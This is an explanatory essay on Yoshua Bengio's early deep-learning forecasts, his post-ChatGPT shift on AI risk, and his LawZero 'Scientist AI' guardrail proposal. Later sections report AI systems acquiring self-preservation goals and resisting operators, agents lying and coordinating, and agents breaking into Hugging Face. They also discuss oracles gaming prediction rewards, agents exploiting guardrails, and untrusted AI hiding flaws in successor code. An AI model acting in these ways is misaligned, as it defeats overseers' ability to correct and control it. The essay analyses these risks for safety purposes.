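A task that Bengio and his student Caglar Gulcehre had devised made him worry about optimisation. A network had to recognise several objects in a picture and then apply a logical rule to them, such as whether any two were of the same kind. Every standard method they tried failed, including deep networks with pretraining. A deep network solved the task easily once its middle layer had learned to recognise the objects. Bengio suspected that learning abstract ideas might require something like human culture, in which people pass on concepts that they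 would rarely discover alone. He also listed more modest remedies, such as changes to a network's units and connections, and these accounted for most of the later progress. The main ones were rectifiers and the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and so gives the error signal a direct path back. These changes made networks with 50 layers routine.

Inference here means working out the hidden causes of what a system observes. Bengio imagined a hazy scene with ten people, each of whom could be any of 100 individuals and had five uncertain yes-or-no attributes. Even if only 1 per cent of the combinations were plausible, there would be

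0.01 × (2⁵ × 100)¹⁰ ≈ 10³³

of them, far too many to examine. His radical proposal was to stop representing the hidden causes explicitly. A network should instead learn directly to predict any part of the data from any other part. This was the best forecast in the paper, since predicting missing words is a simple case of it. Bengio also described recent proofs that a denoising autoencoder implicitly learns how probability varies across the data, which makes it possible to generate new examples. Diffusion models, which now produce images and video by removing noise step by step, rest on the same mathematical connection.

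Bengio considered separating the underlying factors the most ambitious of the four challenges and the most likely to have far-reaching effects. He wrote that a representation that kept the factors apart would be "almost like pre-solving any possible task". Tests of image models by Uselis and colleagues found only partial separation. Language models became useful for a huge range of tasks anyway, so thorough separation seems to have been less necessary than he thought.

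Bengio had mixed expectations about scale. He wrote that AI would need much larger models and noted that larger ones systematically worked better. One of his proposals was conditional computation, in which each input activates only a small part of the network. Many large language models now do this. The largest Qwen 3 model, for instance, has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each word fragment.

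But he also expected training computation to grow "much worse than linearly" with model size. In his experiments with Yann Dauphin, each unit added to a large network eventually corrected less than one training error, which is worse than having each new unit memorise one misclassified example. These experiments held the number of training steps fixed, which may have made large networks look worse than they were. Computation did grow faster than model size, if only because developers train larger models on more text, and doubling both roughly quadruples it. But the diminishing returns that Bengio feared did not stop progress. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, and wrote noticeably better text than its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor.

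Even then, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote in their 2021 article that deep learning had deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They described its use for tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps as "still in its infancy". Language models have since learned to work through long problems in mathematics and programming. Developers did not rely on scale alone, as they added reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. But they built on large pretrained transformers, the type of network that already dominated language processing in 2021, and needed few of the new designs the article had proposed. By then, Bengio had already revised his expectations, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

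## How Bengio's view of AI risk changed

In the years around the AMA, Bengio thought AI that could threaten humanity was too far off to worry about much. ChatGPT changed his mind in the winter of 2022–23, and he has worked to prevent such a threat ever since. He now believes he knows how to build AI that stays under human control, yet his public warnings have become more urgent.

### What he said before ChatGPT

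In 2012 Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, University Affairs reported in 2024. "But ask me again in 10 years," he added. ChatGPT appeared almost exactly ten years later.

In a Reddit AMA of his own in January 2015, Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in worrying about superintelligence. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a reporter asked Bengio about Musk's claim that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The reporter wrote that Bengio "addressed the present, without slamming the door on the future unknown". The reporter considered the worry hysterical, which makes the account of Bengio leaving the possibility open more believable. The article also displays an unattributed remark that machines were far from having even a mouse's intelligence. The remark resembles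 what Bengio said in 2012, but it may not be his.

A year later Bengio gave a fuller answer in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), an interview for MIT Technology Review. Asked whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control, he replied that machines learned slowly from millions of examples and improved themselves only "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". He joked that the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He thought people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about misuse: military applications, advertising clever enough to manipulate people, and the loss of many jobs. He also said that to understand language, a machine would have to read a paragraph and answer any question about it roughly as a person would, and that "we are still far from that".

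His answer on self-improvement described the methods of 2016 and left open what later methods might do. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted Bengio among the sceptics of imminent extinction-level AI. One commenter objected that the interview dealt thoroughly with whether the danger was imminent but passed over dangers that were further off. The criticism was fair, and Bengio later criticised himself in much the same way.

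David Krueger, then a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory, commented on the same post that Bengio "has moved on this issue". Krueger wanted researchers to take the risk seriously, so he may have been quick to see progress, but he was well placed to judge because he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times.

Bengio's view changed slowly. In 2017 he helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. In a 2018 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried*, he said he disliked the idea of an AI race between countries. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of a capable AI whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio understood the argument but did not change his research. That October, Synced (2019) reported that he disagreed with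 people who thought larger datasets, bigger models and faster chips would be enough.

### Why ChatGPT changed his mind

Bengio explained his earlier reasoning in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly from AI well before then. He had also thought human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

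The other beliefs depended heavily on the first one, so a large enough change in the expected timing was bound to undermine them. If human-level AI is a century away, the benefits will almost certainly come first and today's methods will probably be obsolete by then.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely achieved "mastery of language", which he had not expected. They could also do most of what he had asked of a machine in 2016, when his test was whether it could answer questions about a paragraph.

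GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Bengio had spent years trying to give neural networks this ability, and his papers had argued that they lacked some of what it required. Yet he thought GPT-4 probably had no fundamentally new design, only more computing power and more or better training. This undermined his belief that human-level AI would look unfamiliar. The dangerous systems might be larger versions of existing ones, and when he read more about AI safety, he found that nobody knew how to make such systems controllable.

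He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence. Counted from the essay, that is 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to say whether he was right. The estimate was an expert's judgement rather than the output of a forecasting model. He based it partly on his own research, since he had been working for over two years on a method that he thought might supply the missing reasoning.

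His hope that the benefits would come first also weakened, because the same systems could be both useful and dangerous. Language models contained a great deal of knowledge about people and society, and anyone could adapt a harmless model for malicious purposes with a little extra training, at almost no cost. With a program called AutoGPT, people could just as cheaply turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on the internet.

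Bengio also did not expect progress to stop at the human level. He adopted Hinton's argument that computers can calculate exactly and copy what they have learned to one another, whereas human speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second. If a machine learned as well as a person, it could therefore learn from far more experience.

In spring 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though he was the more optimistic of the two, according to Fortune (2023). AI companies did not stop, but Bengio thought the letter had coincided with a radical shift in opinion, because many people who had kept quiet about their worries could now speak.

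### How he explains the delay

Bengio has given somewhat different accounts of his earlier attitude. In the 2023 essay he wrote that for most of his career he had not considered that others might use his research to cause harm, and that he had been "wrong and short-sighted". But in a 2024 University Affairs profile he said that "only a few nuts like me were saying we needed to be careful". The profile links this remark to the 1990s and to malicious uses of AI.

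The remark fits the mid-2010s better, since he did warn of misuse in 2016. The essay is more credible about the 1990s because it is his own detailed account and is unflattering to him. Neither version is evidence that he warned early about loss of control, the danger that people will be unable to correct or stop an AI that acts against their interests.

His explanation has also become more psychological. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future. He had known the arguments for more than a decade, partly through Krueger, but he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reminded him that The New York Times had quoted him in 2019 as calling such fears "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had probably meant the plot of the *Terminator*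 films, but he did not deny being dismissive.

Bengio told Wiblin that reason alone had not been enough to change his behaviour, and that he needed a second emotion to oppose the first. That emotion came from thinking about his children and grandchild. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he called it "love, not fear".

This explanation may well be right, but it does not show that his old beliefs were unreasonable. In 2014 the best image classifiers still made mistakes that a child would not, and there was little sign that language models would soon hold a conversation. The same explanation can also be used against anyone. Wiblin pointed out that sceptics say safety researchers want to believe their own work is important. Bengio agreed that each of the sceptics' arguments needs an answer, and that he and Wiblin might be wrong.

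### Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Its design responds to the problems he sees in current training, which he described in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). Language models pick up human aims such as self-preservation from the writing they learn to imitate, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for success. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that gets better at achieving goals may also get better at resisting its operators. In University Affairs, Bengio compared this to a trained bear that becomes clever enough to leave its cage and take the fish for itself.

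A Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true. As Bengio told 80,000 Hours, it could learn from the same text as a language model, with one change. Labels would mark most statements as something a person said, which may be false. A much smaller number, such as theorems with checked proofs and the outputs of computer programs, would carry a different label that marks them as facts. The system would then look for the explanations that best account for all of this, following Bayes' rule:

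P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

The last term favours simple explanations. Suppose thousands of people write that the Earth is flat. A flat Earth would explain their posts, but so would a shared false belief. The second explanation also fits everything else known about the planet, so it remains the better explanation however many posts there are. Users could then ask about the world itself by phrasing their question in the form reserved for facts. A language model, by contrast, has learned what a person would probably say.

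Safety researchers had long considered building an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. But they had found that if training rewards an oracle for how accurate its predictions turn out to be, it could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by killing everyone. Bengio proposes scoring the system only on how well it explains past data. Training would never use the consequences of its answers, so the system would have no reason to prefer one consequence to another.

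Bengio plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by society. Later he wants to build an agent from the predictor by asking it which actions would probably achieve the user's goal without causing harm. A clever agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, so he would train the agent and guardrail as one network and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail's estimates were uncertain.

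He says he can prove that such a system would have a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord, about the same as an untrained network doing so by luck. As of April 2026, he had not yet published the proof. The guarantee would apply only to a model trained from scratch under particular conditions, and it would not protect against people who deliberately use the system for harm.

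This mathematical work made him more hopeful. In October 2025 he was still warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" might cause human extinction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, 2025). Three months later he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" (*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, 2026). Three years earlier, he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem.

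### The critics

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has said that today's AI systems do not pose catastrophic risks, according to Goldman. In 2015 he told Popular Science that people confused intelligence with autonomy, and that a machine could have one without the other. Bengio's design relies on the same distinction. But unlike LeCun, Bengio thinks companies are adding autonomy as fast as they can, because customers pay for agents.

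Events in 2026 supported Bengio on that point. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The break-in shows that current agents can seriously violate their developers' wishes, but it was far from the kind of catastrophe that LeCun's claim was about.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but put present harms first, such as discrimination, lost jobs and the effects of chatbots on children. They fear that talk of extinction diverts attention from people AI is already hurting. Bengio has worked on some of these harms himself. He told 80,000 Hours that advocates need to talk about jobs and children because the public already cares about them, but he worried that governments might deal with those problems and stop there. The two sides compete for politicians' time but less over remedies, because independent checks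 on AI companies could help with both kinds of harm.

The most practical objection is that Scientist AI will come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, while the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions. Wiblin also questioned the priorities, saying that if patching current systems cut the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, that would be worth four times as much as removing the last 10. Bengio replied that the world should do both, and that his plan would produce something useful at each stage. LawZero could soon make a guardrail by training an existing model further, and build the full agent later.

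But that quick version would lack the mathematical guarantee, which applies only to models trained from scratch. Bengio thinks it would "probably" be fine anyway. In April, he still had to show that the extra training made models more honest without making them less capable. He also hopes that a network that learns what a fact is from mathematics and programs will apply that idea to psychology and politics, where there are few certain facts to learn from. If it doesn't, he expects it to report low confidence. That would be safe, but a guardrail that is unsure about most human affairs would block many harmless requests, and companies might not want it.

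Bengio's remarks on motivated reasoning also apply to his new confidence. He has again devoted his career to one approach and naturally wants it to work. He told Wiblin that everyone has this bias, "including me". He admitted to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic AI risks share his optimism.

### Confidence and alarm in 2026

Transformer's *'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026) reported that within weeks of the Goldman interview, Bengio warned that "the pace of advances is still much greater" than progress in managing the risks. This warning is compatible with his position in the interview, because it was about what companies and governments are doing, while the interview was about what researchers can build.

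At a meeting at UN headquarters in September, Bengio said that serious danger arises when an AI has a goal that conflicts with human interests, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Scientist AI is meant to remove the conflicting goal. Meanwhile, companies are making other systems more capable and giving them more freedom to act. Bengio thought it "almost certain" that some AIs would get through people's defences if this continued without a solution to the problem of goals.

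A technical solution would also leave open the question of who controls the AI. In April he told 80,000 Hours that he could now see how to prevent loss of control, so a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship was probably the greater danger. He wants a treaty in which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that a group of governments could oppress everyone else, or their own citizens. Bengio admitted that he could not guarantee they wouldn't, but he thought ten governments would be harder to corrupt than one.

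After the summer's incidents, Bengio spoke mostly about loss of control. On 9 September, he wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) that the incidents had given "a real-world preview" of it. A week later, he compared AI to nuclear weapons as an international problem in an interview with the news agency AFP, which The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The next day, Canada and Germany gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, about US$216 million. This weakens the objection about money, though Bengio has said that a full-scale model would cost billions.

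On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions". *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he asked governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do nuclear power. Executives of three leading AI companies briefed the same meeting, amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Bengio had played down that possibility in 2016. He now considers it reckless to let an untrusted AI design its successor, because it could hide flaws in the code that people would never find.

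In October he wrote directly to the companies' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), a letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and told himself that others would fix any problem in time. He wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to information that outsiders lack, but thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

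In the same letter, Bengio wrote that he had "never been more confident" that there was a path to AI under human control, and that LawZero lacked time and people. He did not expect governments to regulate soon enough. In November he was still criticising the lack of independent oversight, and Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported his complaint that humanity had become a guinea pig. By then, LawZero was preparing to open in Berlin.
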